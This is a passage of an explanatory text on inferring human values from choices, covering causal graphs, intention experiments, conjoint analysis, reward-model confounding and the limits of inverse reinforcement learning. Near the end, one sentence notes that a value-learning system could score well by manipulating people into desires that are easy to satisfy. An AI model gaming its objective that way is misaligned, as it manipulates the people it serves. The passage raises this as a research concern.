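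Chauhan and colleagues chose the graph with 91 arrows, produced by the DirectLiNGAM algorithm, because it fitted the data best. DirectLiNGAM assumes continuous variables with linear relationships, but they had converted all their data into yes-or-no answers and ordered categories. One of the resulting estimates is that owning more vehicles makes people more likely to walk. They caution that a good fit doesn't prove a graph's causal assumptions.

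For the comparison, Chauhan and colleagues also assumed that nothing outside their list of variables affects how people travel. This is doubtful even for the arrows on which the algorithms agreed, since wanting to drive can lead people both to buy a car and to travel by car. All four algorithms drew an arrow from race to the number of vehicles. Chauhan and colleagues say race probably stands in for social and economic factors missing from the data, and they do not conclude that it causes car ownership.

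Values and motives are hidden, so the algorithms most relevant to them are those that look for hidden variables. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example that uses a personality questionnaire. Nearly 20,000 people rated how far they agreed with 50 statements, such as "I am the life of the party". There were ten statements for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

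A pattern in the correlations between answers can be a clue to a hidden variable. Suppose a single trait is the only thing connecting four answers, and it correlates with them at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between any two answers is the product of their correlations with the trait. The first two answers then correlate at 0.56 and the last two at 0.30, while the first and third correlate at 0.48 and the second and fourth at 0.35. As a result, 0.56 × 0.30 and 0.48 × 0.35 both equal 0.168. Four unrelated causes would be unlikely to produce this equality, so an algorithm can use it as evidence of a common cause.

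The original analysis, in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023), used a method based on constraints of this general kind. In the resulting graph, most of the statements about each trait cluster together. The graph also has arrows between hidden variables and a few directly between answers, including one between two of the openness statements.

The clustering is a useful check because psychologists designed the questionnaire around those five traits, so the right answer was already known. The arrows between the hidden variables have no such check, and Zheng and colleagues advise treating them as hypotheses. A hidden variable might match a known trait, mix several, reflect respondents' habit of agreeing with everything, or result from the method's own assumptions. A researcher can also lower a threshold in the method's settings until another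 hidden variable appears.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that language models should not supply arrows or directions to a discovery algorithm, because nobody could tell whether an arrow came from the data or from text the model was trained on. Language models can still explain the options and help run the analysis.

### Experiments that change intentions

Psychologists have a ready-made graph to test by experiment, the *theory of planned behaviour*.

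```
attitude ------------> intention ----> behaviour
social norms --------> intention
perceived control ---> intention
perceived control -------------------> behaviour
```

*The utility of the integrated behavior change model* explains that attitude is a person's view of whether the behaviour is a good idea, social norms are the pressure the person feels from others, and perceived control is how easy the person thinks the behaviour would be. All three affect behaviour through intention. For the flu jab, they might be a woman's opinion of the vaccine, what her colleagues expect of her, and whether she thinks she can get to the clinic. The theory also predicts that intentions have more effect when people have more control, so perceived control has its own arrow to behaviour. Attitude and social norms have no such arrow, so intention should screen them off from behaviour. Two women who are equally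 determined to have the jab and equally sure they can get to the clinic should be equally likely to have it, whatever they think of vaccines.

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reviews studies that measured people's attitudes and intentions first and their behaviour later. Intention correlated with behaviour at 0.42 and attitude at 0.30. Past behaviour may confound these correlations, because somebody who exercised last year will probably both intend to exercise and do it. When researchers adjusted for past behaviour, the correlation for attitude was 0.14. It fell to 0.04 when they also held intention fixed, a drop that the theory predicts.

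The results of experiments are less clear-cut. The best-known summary is *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), by the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran. It covers 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to groups, succeeded in strengthening one group's intentions, and then compared the groups' behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.66 on intention and d = 0.36 on behaviour, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

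If the measurements follow a bell curve, d = 0.66 means that the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than 75% of the comparison group. If half the comparison group performed a yes-or-no behaviour, d = 0.36 would mean that about 64% of the treated group performed it. Later reviews, which Conner and Norman summarise, found the same pattern.

| Review | Experiments | Effect on intention (d) | Effect on behaviour (d) |
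|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006: many behaviours | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012: physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and others, 2016: physical activity and diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The interventions in these experiments are possible instruments for intention. If they changed behaviour only through intention, a rise of one standard deviation in intention would raise behaviour by 0.36 / 0.66, or 0.55 standard deviations. But Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that barely changed intentions (d = 0.07) and still changed behaviour (d = 0.20). A programme that teaches people to plan their exercise, for example, might help them exercise more without strengthening their intention to do so. If the 47 successful experiments had similar effects that bypassed intention, the estimated effect of intention on behaviour halves to (0.36 − 0.20) / (0.66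 − 0.07), or 0.27. This correction is rough because the two sets of experiments differed in other ways.

The arrow from attitude has a similar problem. Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy*, combined randomised experiments on the causes of intention. Conner and Norman report that the 87 interventions that changed attitudes (d = 0.47) also changed intentions (0.48) and behaviour (0.38). The change in intention accounted for only part of the change in behaviour. This suggests another path from attitude to behaviour, although the correlations had suggested that intention fully screens off attitude. Neither result is conclusive, because nobody assigned intentions at random, even in the experiments, and an unmeasured factor may have affected both intention and behaviour.

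The figures for how easily intentions change are also too high to apply to a typical campaign, because these reviews left out interventions that failed to change intentions. A review of 70 interventions that aimed to change intentions, whether or not they succeeded, found an average effect of 0.34, about half of Webb and Sheeran's 0.66.

The strength of an arrow can also depend on other variables. Webb and Sheeran found that changing people's intentions had more effect on behaviour they had more control over, and less on behaviour they perform often and in the same setting, where habit tends to take over. A colleague who has the jab every October when the nurse comes round would probably have it whether or not a campaign strengthened her intention. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites an estimate that about 47%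 of people who intend to do something don't do it.

### Randomising the features of the options

Researchers can easily change the options a person chooses between, but they find it hard to change her intention without changing something else. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between two imaginary options whose features a computer has set at random. Market researchers have used conjoint analysis since the early 1970s, and Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto showed how to interpret its results as causal effects in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014).

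Ordinary survey experiments can make it hard to tell which feature caused a reaction. In one study, researchers showed people a news story about an immigrant and varied the immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Any difference in people's reactions could have come from one of these, or from the education or religion that readers inferred from them. If a computer sets each feature separately, researchers can avoid this problem and estimate the effect of each.

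In one experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues asked Americans to choose between two hypothetical presidential candidates with randomly assigned values for eight features, including religion, profession, income and military service. The features allow 186,624 different candidates, and each person saw six pairs. In another experiment, people acted as immigration officials and chose whom to admit. For that one, the researchers excluded some combinations that made no sense, such as a doctor who had never been to college.

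The main result of such an experiment is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which is the change in an option's chance of being chosen when one feature changes, averaged over the respondents, the option's other features and the rival options. Estimating it requires no assumption about how people decide, such as whether they maximise utility or look at one feature and ignore the rest. But the AMCE measures only a feature's total effect on the choice and does not separate the beliefs and motives behind it. For example, a respondent may favour candidates who are doctors because she values medical knowledge or because she wrongly thinks that doctors make better presidents.

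Averaging over people can also hide what most of them want. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is perfectly rational.

Suppose 100 people choose between candidates. A computer gives each candidate feature A with a probability of one half, and does the same for feature B.

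- 40 people choose the candidate with A. If the two candidates are the same on A, they choose the one with B.
- 60 people choose the candidate with B. If the two candidates are the same on B, they choose the one *without* A.

If the candidates are identical, everybody tosses a coin. Among the 40, a candidate with A wins every vote when the rival lacks A, which happens half the time. The other half of the time, the rival also has A, and the choice depends on B, which favours each candidate equally often. The candidate therefore gets ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75% of the 40's votes. The same reasoning gives the other figures.

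| | Average vote share with A | Average vote share without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 | 75% | 25% | +50 points |
| The 60 | 37.5% | 62.5% | −25 points |
| All 100 | 52.5% | 47.5% | +5 points |

The AMCE of A is +5 points, although 60% of people dislike A. The 40% who like A affect the AMCE more because they look at A first, whereas the other 60% consider it only when the candidates are tied on B.

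Defenders of the AMCE reply that this is what it should measure. Vote share is the outcome that election researchers study most often, and a candidate with A would get 5 points more of the vote on average. A simple count of how many voters like a feature can be a worse measure. Most voters are right-handed and might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate, but that preference would rarely decide a vote. Defenders also point out that averages of causal effects always have this property. A drug can help patients on average while slightly harming most of them.

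The reply is right about vote shares, but a candidate may care more about winning. In the example, the 60 voters are a majority and all vote the same way whenever the candidates differ, so they decide every such election. Having A therefore lowers a candidate's chance of winning from 62.5% to 37.5%, though it raises the average vote share. Defenders accept that the chance of winning is a separate quantity and that estimating it from conjoint data requires a statistical model of how people vote.

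The AMCE also depends on which other features the candidates have. If every candidate had B, the 60 would always decide by A. The effect of A would then be +50 points among the 40 and −50 among the 60, or −10 overall, even though the voters and their preferences would be the same.

The average is a poor guide to what people value in either case. A logit model fitted to the pooled choices would describe a voter who mildly likes A, but nobody in the example has that preference. Six answers per person are usually too few to estimate each respondent's preferences separately. A researcher who just wanted to know how many people like A could ask everyone to choose between two candidates who differ only in A.

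### Preference data for language models

Developers of language models collect a similar kind of data, usually without the randomisation. A user types a request, sees two answers and picks the better one. Developers then train a scoring model, called a reward model, on these picks. It uses the logit rule to predict each pick from the difference between the two answers' scores. As with utility, only differences are identifiable, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a request would change no prediction.

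Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar set out assumptions under which such data would reveal what people would prefer in cases that nobody has observed.

1. **Consistency.** The recorded pick is the one that this user would make when shown this request and these answers.
2. **No hidden confounding.** Which requests and answers people see is unrelated to what they would prefer.
3. **Positivity.** Every combination of a request and two answers has some chance of appearing.
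4. **Latent sufficiency.** A limited set of features, such as accuracy and length, captures everything about a text that affects its score.
5. **Latent positivity.** Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

The third assumption can't realistically hold for language because there are too many possible texts. The fourth and fifth replace it. If they and the first two hold, a developer can predict the preference between two new answers from old answers with the same features.

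The second assumption fails easily when users write their own requests. A doctor is more likely than other users to ask about an obscure disease and to prefer an answer full of medical terms. A language model trained on such choices might give a patient who asks about the same disease an answer written for a specialist.

The fifth can fail even without confounding, as Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar show with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers already scored for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They simulated the choices of a user who gives truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions a weight of three quarters. They then trained reward models on only the texts and the choices, using sets of 15,000 comparisons in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. They tested the models on new comparisons, some with the same correlation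 as in training and some in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training data | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy when the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Comparisons show how the user weighs two qualities against each other only when the qualities conflict, and such comparisons are rare when the qualities are highly correlated. If the two qualities follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of comparisons in which they conflict is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which falls from 50% at zero correlation to 14% at 0.9. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. Some conflicting comparisons remain, so collecting more data would eventually provide enough of them.

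Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar's second experiment adds confounding. It uses a well-known set of comparisons in which some people asked for assistance and judged how helpful the answers were, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and judged how harmless the answers were. Other researchers had since added artificial judgements of each type of request by the opposite standard. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar could therefore vary how often the standard matched the type of request, from half the time (no confounding) to always.

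They trained three reward models and gave each one the standard that applied to each comparison. The basic model treats the standard as one more input. The two-headed model first summarises the text in the same way for both standards, then scores the summary separately for each. The adversarial model adds a second network that predicts the standard from the summary, and training penalises summaries that make this easy. The aim is to stop the model from using the type of request as a shortcut. The table gives their accuracy on requests that did not match the standard, such as a harmful request judged for helpfulness.

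| How often standard and request matched in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model helped most when confounding was strong but incomplete. At 100% confounding, it did slightly worse than the basic model because the training data contained no examples of people judging the other group's requests.

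As confounding increased from none to complete, the basic model's accuracy on requests that matched the standard rose from 60.9% to 64.1%. A developer who tested the model only on data collected in the usual way could easily miss the damage and think the model had improved.

These experiments were easier than the real task in one respect, because the researchers knew which standard each person was applying. Users don't normally state their objectives, so Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from background information and past conversations. They also suggest generating pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, which would make the data more like the data from a conjoint experiment.

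*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies the first suggestion to systems that learn behaviour from people's comparisons. A person watches two attempts at a task, picks the better one and gives a reason, such as "avoids collisions". The paper's method, ReCouPLe, represents the reason as a direction in the space of numbers a computer uses to encode meaning. It then trains the reward model to score attempts mainly by how they differ along that direction.

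Knowing a person's reason for a choice could help when two features have always occurred together. If every attempt that avoided collisions was also slow, we could tell which of the two she cared about from her reason, but not from her picks alone. The same reason can apply to a new task, so the model can reuse what it has learned. Hwang and colleagues report that, in the best cases, their reward models were 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when the usual correlations changed, and systems trained with them performed twice as well on new tasks.

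The method depends on people knowing why they chose. Someone who says she picked an attempt for its safety may really have liked its smooth movements, and the model would then learn the wrong feature with more confidence. Researchers could check by showing her two equally smooth attempts, only one of which avoids a collision, and then two equally safe attempts, only one of which is smooth.

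## Separating values from beliefs and mistakes

An experiment can show that a leaflet or a shorter trip changes what a woman does without showing what she wants. An observer can see only her choice, which depends on her values, her beliefs and how she turns them into a decision.

```
dislike of flu (hidden) ----> choice (observed)
belief (hidden) ------------> choice
choice rule (hidden) -------> choice
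```

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Someone who knows that Ben hates anchovies will suspect a mistake, but that knowledge must come from other things Ben has said or done. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices, lists this ambiguity among the basic problems that both fields share: many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

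### What new information reveals

Maria dislikes flu by 10 units and believes the jab cuts her risk by 0.2, while Joan dislikes flu by 5 units and believes it cuts hers by 0.4. The inconvenience of the jab is 1 unit for both, so each has a net utility of 1 and has the jab 73% of the time.

Suppose a doctor tells both women that the true reduction is 0.4, and they believe it. Maria's net utility rises to 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and her probability of having the jab rises to 95%. Joan already believed the figure, so she stays at 73%. An observer who previously knew only that each woman's belief times her dislike came to 2 can now tell how much each dislikes flu.

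The experiment works only if the information changes beliefs and nothing else. If the doctor also describes a bad case of flu so vividly that Joan's dislike doubles to 10, her chance of having the jab will also rise to 95%, and the observer will mistake her for Maria. A comparison group that hears the description without the number would reveal this effect. Maria might also only half trust the doctor and settle on 0.3. She would then have the jab 88% of the time, and an observer who assumed she believed 0.4 would estimate her dislike of flu at 7.5. Asking her afterwards what she believes would help.

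Without an experiment, an observer can still give a range. If Maria's dislike of flu is between 5 and 10, her probability after hearing the true figure must be between 73% and 95%. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to AI systems. It represents an agent's picture of the world as a structural causal model. Behaviour only partly identifies that model, so the paper works out which actions the agent might take when its surroundings change.

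### Reversing every sign

Now imagine a woman who longs for flu. Catching it would raise her utility by 10 units, and she enjoys the trip and the sore arm by 1 unit. She believes that the jab cuts her risk by 0.2, so having it changes her utility by −0.2 × 10 + 1 = −1. But her choice rule is also reversed, and she tends to pick whatever is worse for her:

P = 1 / (1 + e^V).

With V = −1 this gives 73%, the same as for Maria. No experiment will tell the two apart.

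| | Maria's net utility | Reversed woman's net utility | Probability of jab for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the jab cuts her risk by 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 73% |
| Learns that it cuts her risk by 0.4 | 3 | −3 | 95% |
| Learns that it is useless | −1 | 1 | 27% |
| Believes 0.2 and gets a payment worth 1 unit to Maria | 2 | −2 | 88% |

The payment doesn't help because the reversed woman dislikes money as much as Maria likes it. Asking her wouldn't help either if speaking is another action she gets backwards. We reject this description because we assume people are better than that at getting what they want, an assumption that doesn't come from the choices.

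Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so observing more of her choices can't identify her reward function.

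A system that acts for people can therefore go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and others to show that, whatever the system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They give three absurd explanations that have very short programs once the behaviour is known.

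| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and produces her behaviour | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants only to do what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else and always fails |

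A program for any of the absurd explanations can run the program for the correct one to get the behaviour, and needs only a few more lines. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person may change their judgement after hearing an argument.

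Critics have replied that the same reasoning would imply that physicists can't find laws of nature, which they do. A list of everything that ever happens could pass for a law of nature, and its program would be hardly longer than that of the true laws. The critics add that a complicated explanation may still be the shortest available. If something like a planner and a reward function generates Maria's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may contain both.

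That is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't apply to the reversed woman. Her model has the same equations as Maria's with different signs, so it is no longer than Maria's. The comparison with physics also fails, because a physicist can use either of two sets of laws that predict the same events, whereas a system that books medical appointments will protect Maria from flu under one explanation and expose her to it under the other.

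### How much rationality to assume

Another reply is that observers need only modest assumptions about human rationality. Assuming that people usually choose what is better for them rules out the reversed woman, and the experiment with the doctor then gives the right answer for Maria and Joan. Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that a few assumptions and plenty of data will be enough. The remaining dispute is about how many assumptions are needed and whether anyone can state them exactly.

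They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which reward functions are plausible. A follow-up, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), gives examples. One is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes. People rarely bother to state such things, and according to the paper, writing a complete list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

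Knowing how a person reaches a decision may reduce the number of assumptions needed to infer their values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may call because she wants his money and believes, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and believes, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

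An observer who could see Alice's reasoning could tell the two cases apart. In one, she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half. In the other, she judges it from Bob's manner and calls because it is below one half. A causal graph of her decision would show whether she relies on the cards or on Bob's manner, and an experimenter could check by making Bob look nervous. She would still call if she relied on the cards, but fold if she relied on his manner. However, an Alice who wants the money and thinks confident players are bluffing would fold too, so the observer also has to know what she takes confidence to mean. Armstrong and Mindermann have the same reservation about reading her reasoning directly.

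### Temptation and delay

Before this theorem appeared, researchers had begun to build particular mistakes into their models. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for only 1 / (1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so a person takes $100 today. If both payments are 30 days later, the $110 counts as $3.44 and the $100 as $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the 30th day arrives.

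Evans and colleagues simulate a diner who goes out three times, ending up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, the diner takes a longer route that avoids one of the doughnut shops. A model without temptation infers that the diner prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, and 54% of the 50 people shown the same trips agreed, which is close to an even split. The comparison can only show that the model's inferences match people's judgments, since a simulated diner has no true preference beyond the one its designers give it.

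The flu jab also involves delay, because the sore arm comes today and any flu comes later. Suppose Ruth dislikes flu by 20 units but gives half weight to anything in the future. At the clinic door, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2, so she has the jab 73% of the time, as Maria does. If both learn that the true reduction is 0.4, both will have the jab 95% of the time, so the experiment that distinguished Maria from Joan can't distinguish Maria from Ruth.

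A change of timing can tell Ruth and Maria apart. If a nurse asks them in September to commit to a jab in October, the trip and the sore arm also lie in the future, so Ruth halves those as well. Her net utility is 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 and she agrees 82% of the time, while Maria stays at 73%. The observer now knows that Ruth discounts the future, but still has to decide whether that is a mistake. If it is, her dislike of flu is 20 units and she would be better off with a binding appointment. If she cares less about next winter than about today, the appointment forces her to act on a preference she no longer has.

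### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any list of mistakes will be incomplete, so it matters how wrong the inferred values can be when the model is nearly correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove worst-case results for the standard models. They measure the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 (the two rank all possible behaviour identically) to 1 (they rank it in opposite orders).

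| What the observer gets slightly wrong | Error that the observer can't rule out |
|---|---|
| How random the person's choices are | None |
| How much she discounts the future | At least 0.5 |
| What each action leads to | At least 0.5 |
| How often she takes each action | Close to 1 |

Misjudging how random a person's choices are doesn't change the inferred ranking of their plans, because the error multiplies every inferred utility by the same factor. An observer who thinks Maria's choices are twice as noisy as they are will put her dislike of flu at 20 instead of 10 and her dislike of inconvenience at 2 instead of 1.

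The result about discounting is more surprising because it holds however small the error is. Suppose Maria multiplies the value of anything a week away by 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98. One reward function that fits her behaviour has an odd extra gain of 980 units for booking a jab and an odd extra loss of 1,000 a week later. At the assumed rate, the later loss is worth 980 today, so the two cancel and the observer has no evidence against them. At Maria's true rate, the loss is worth 990 today, so a system that used this reward function with the correct rate would treat booking a jab as a loss of 10 units, which is as bad as a case of flu.

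Small errors about behaviour matter most when preferences are weak. A woman whose net utility is 0.01 has the jab 50.25% of the time, and one whose net utility is −0.01 has it 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but an observer would need about 160,000 choices to distinguish either from someone tossing a coin. The distance measure doesn't account for the strength of preferences, so it ignores the fact that a mistake about either woman would do her very little harm.

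These theorems limit what an observer can guarantee, but typical errors may be much smaller than the worst case. A reward function that gives 980 units for booking a jab and takes away 1,000 a week later is implausible. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding strange reward functions might avoid some of the worst cases, as long as the true one isn't excluded. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and others (2021) in which wrong models of the person led to large errors and better models led to smaller ones. It also cites work showing that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. An observer who didn't know that the clinic had run out of vaccine would make that mistake.

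Rough models can still be useful where people know the likely results of their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used a model with 360 million parameters to infer drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers usually know where they are going and soon find out which roads are slow, whereas people who have the flu jab never find out whether they would have caught flu without it.

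### Whether noise is a mistake

Even the ordinary logit rule involves a judgement about mistakes. Economists usually assume that its random part stands for reasons the researcher can't see, which implies that everyone chooses what is best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann instead describe the rule as a model of someone who plans imperfectly.

The two readings predict the same choices but imply different policies. On average, 27 out of 100 women like Maria stay at home. If they have good private reasons, such as a sick child, vaccinating them anyway would make them worse off. If they slipped up, vaccinating them would make each of them better off by 1 unit. An observer could interview the women who stayed at home, but would still have to decide whether "I didn't feel like it" is a reason.

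### Learning the shortcuts people use

Many people simplify a decision before they make it. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to learn these simplifications from people's choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Their model first turns each fact about a patient into a score, which may rise steadily, level off or jump at a threshold. One fact may also change how the model scores another. The model then adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals.

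In one study, 15 people saw each patient's number of dependents, expected years of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and number of crimes. In another, 40 people saw a partly different set of facts, including years on the waiting list and obesity. Cousins and colleagues also simulated five decision-makers with known rules, each making 1,000 comparisons. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest.

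| Average accuracy | 15 people | 40 people | 5 simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model recovered the thresholds in the simulations, which are the only cases where the true decision process is known. One simulated decision-maker, for example, gave a patient one point for having any dependents and another for having waited more than six years, and the learned scores jumped at both thresholds. With real people, the model predicts no better than a logistic regression without thresholds, so its accuracy is not evidence that it has found the process they use.

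One real participant seemed to treat one dependent almost the same as two, and to consider the years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents. The participant may believe that what matters is whether anyone relies on the patient. Or the participant may have found counting too much trouble, and would be unhappy if a hospital's computer ignored a second child. The choices fit both explanations, but the learned rule is short enough to read, so researchers could show it to the participant and ask which is right. They couldn't easily do that with a neural network.

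### Generosity, envy and guilt

Another way to isolate values is to tell people exactly what each option will lead to, so that differences in belief about the outcomes can't explain their choices. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) does this with choices about money, showing the outcomes on a screen. Each participant chose between two allocations, each with one amount for the participant and another for a second player. A computer drew all four amounts at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different choices.

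The random amounts avoid a problem with the usual experiment, in which a person divides a fixed sum. If she has kept 7 out of 10 and gives away one more, the other player gains and the gap between them shrinks, so generosity looks the same as a dislike of inequality. An experiment can separate these motives by giving her 3 either way and letting her choose whether the other player gets 3 or 5. A generous person chooses 5, and someone who hates being behind chooses 3.

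Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for utility and selected one with seven parameters. Most people gave some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. They minded being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding. Participants also predicted other players' choices, which separately measured their beliefs about other people's motives. They expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead.

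Even random payoffs don't separate all these motives without help from the formula. Suppose utility is a simple weighted sum of a person's own payoff, the other player's payoff, and the gap between them when she is behind or ahead. Compare two people:

- One cares only about her own payoff, with a weight of 1.
- The other gives a weight of 0.5 to each player's payoff, loses 0.5 for every unit she is behind, and gains 0.5 for every unit she is ahead.

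When the chooser gets 5 and the other player gets 1, utility is 5 for the selfish person and 2.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 5 for the person with mixed motives. When the chooser gets 1 and the other player gets 5, utility is 1 for both types of person. Their utilities are equal for every possible allocation, so no choice can distinguish selfishness from this mixture of generosity, envy and pride. Stanley and colleagues' example formula avoids this problem by raising payoffs and gaps to a power, which they estimate from the data. Separating the motives then depends on people's feelings following that kind of curve.

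The players also met repeatedly and sometimes swapped roles, so they may have been generous partly to earn a favour in a later round.

### Which experiments separate which causes

Different hidden causes call for different experiments. In each row below, two women start out with the same 73% probability of having the jab.

| Intervention | What it separates | Probability of jab afterwards | Judgement that remains |
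|---|---|---|---|
| Information: tell them the true risk reduction is 0.4 | A low estimate of the benefit from a mild dislike of flu | 95% if she underestimated it, 73% if she didn't | Choices based on false beliefs are mistakes |
| Payoff: add a payment worth 1 unit | Weak, steady preferences from strong, erratic ones | 88% if steady, 82% if her stakes and her noise are both twice as large | The payment is worth the same to both, and erratic choices are errors |
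| Time pressure: make them decide at once | Weighing things up from habit | 62% if she weighs things up and haste doubles her noise, 73% if it is habit | Slow choices show values better than quick ones |
| Reminder: mention that she could infect her mother | Forgetting a concern from not having it | 88% if she cares but had forgotten, 73% if she doesn't care | What she does when reminded shows her values better than what she does unprompted |

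All four experiments assume that the intervention changes only one hidden cause. This assumption could fail, for example, if a payment makes the jab seem risky, or if haste makes somebody rely on habit instead of weighing the options less carefully. None of the experiments would detect a woman with every sign reversed.

The judgement about information is the easiest to accept, but it has hard cases. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI system should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. The system could help them get what they want now, or what they would want if their beliefs were accurate.

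Preferring slow choices to quick ones is more contentious. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast intuitions and feelings drive most ethical judgements. If so, a woman who talks herself out of her first reaction may be moving away from her values. The paper's method, tested in two simulated settings, infers how much weight an agent gives to each of several values. It assumes that values are the main guide to behaviour.

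*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses something like a reminder. A robot learns a task from a person's demonstrations. If they show no sign that she cares about some feature of the task, she may not care about it, or she may not have been paying attention to it. The method asks her for more demonstrations in which she attends to the neglected features. It then fits one reward function to both sets, assuming that she paid close attention to those features only in the second. Using a single reward function means assuming that the request revealed a concern she already had rather than creating one.

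The same assumption distinguishes a reminder from manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss people who buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert, which leads a naive system to conclude that they like it. The advert may have given a person a new desire, which she then pursued rationally, or it may have made her act against desires that hadn't changed. Her behaviour before and after the advert fits both explanations. A system that assumed the advert had created a new desire could score well by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy.

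## Computing values from the graph

Suppose an observer has overcome these difficulties and knows a woman's causal beliefs and some of her utilities. The observer will still not know most of what she cares about, because she has never had to make a choice about it.

### The value generalisation problem

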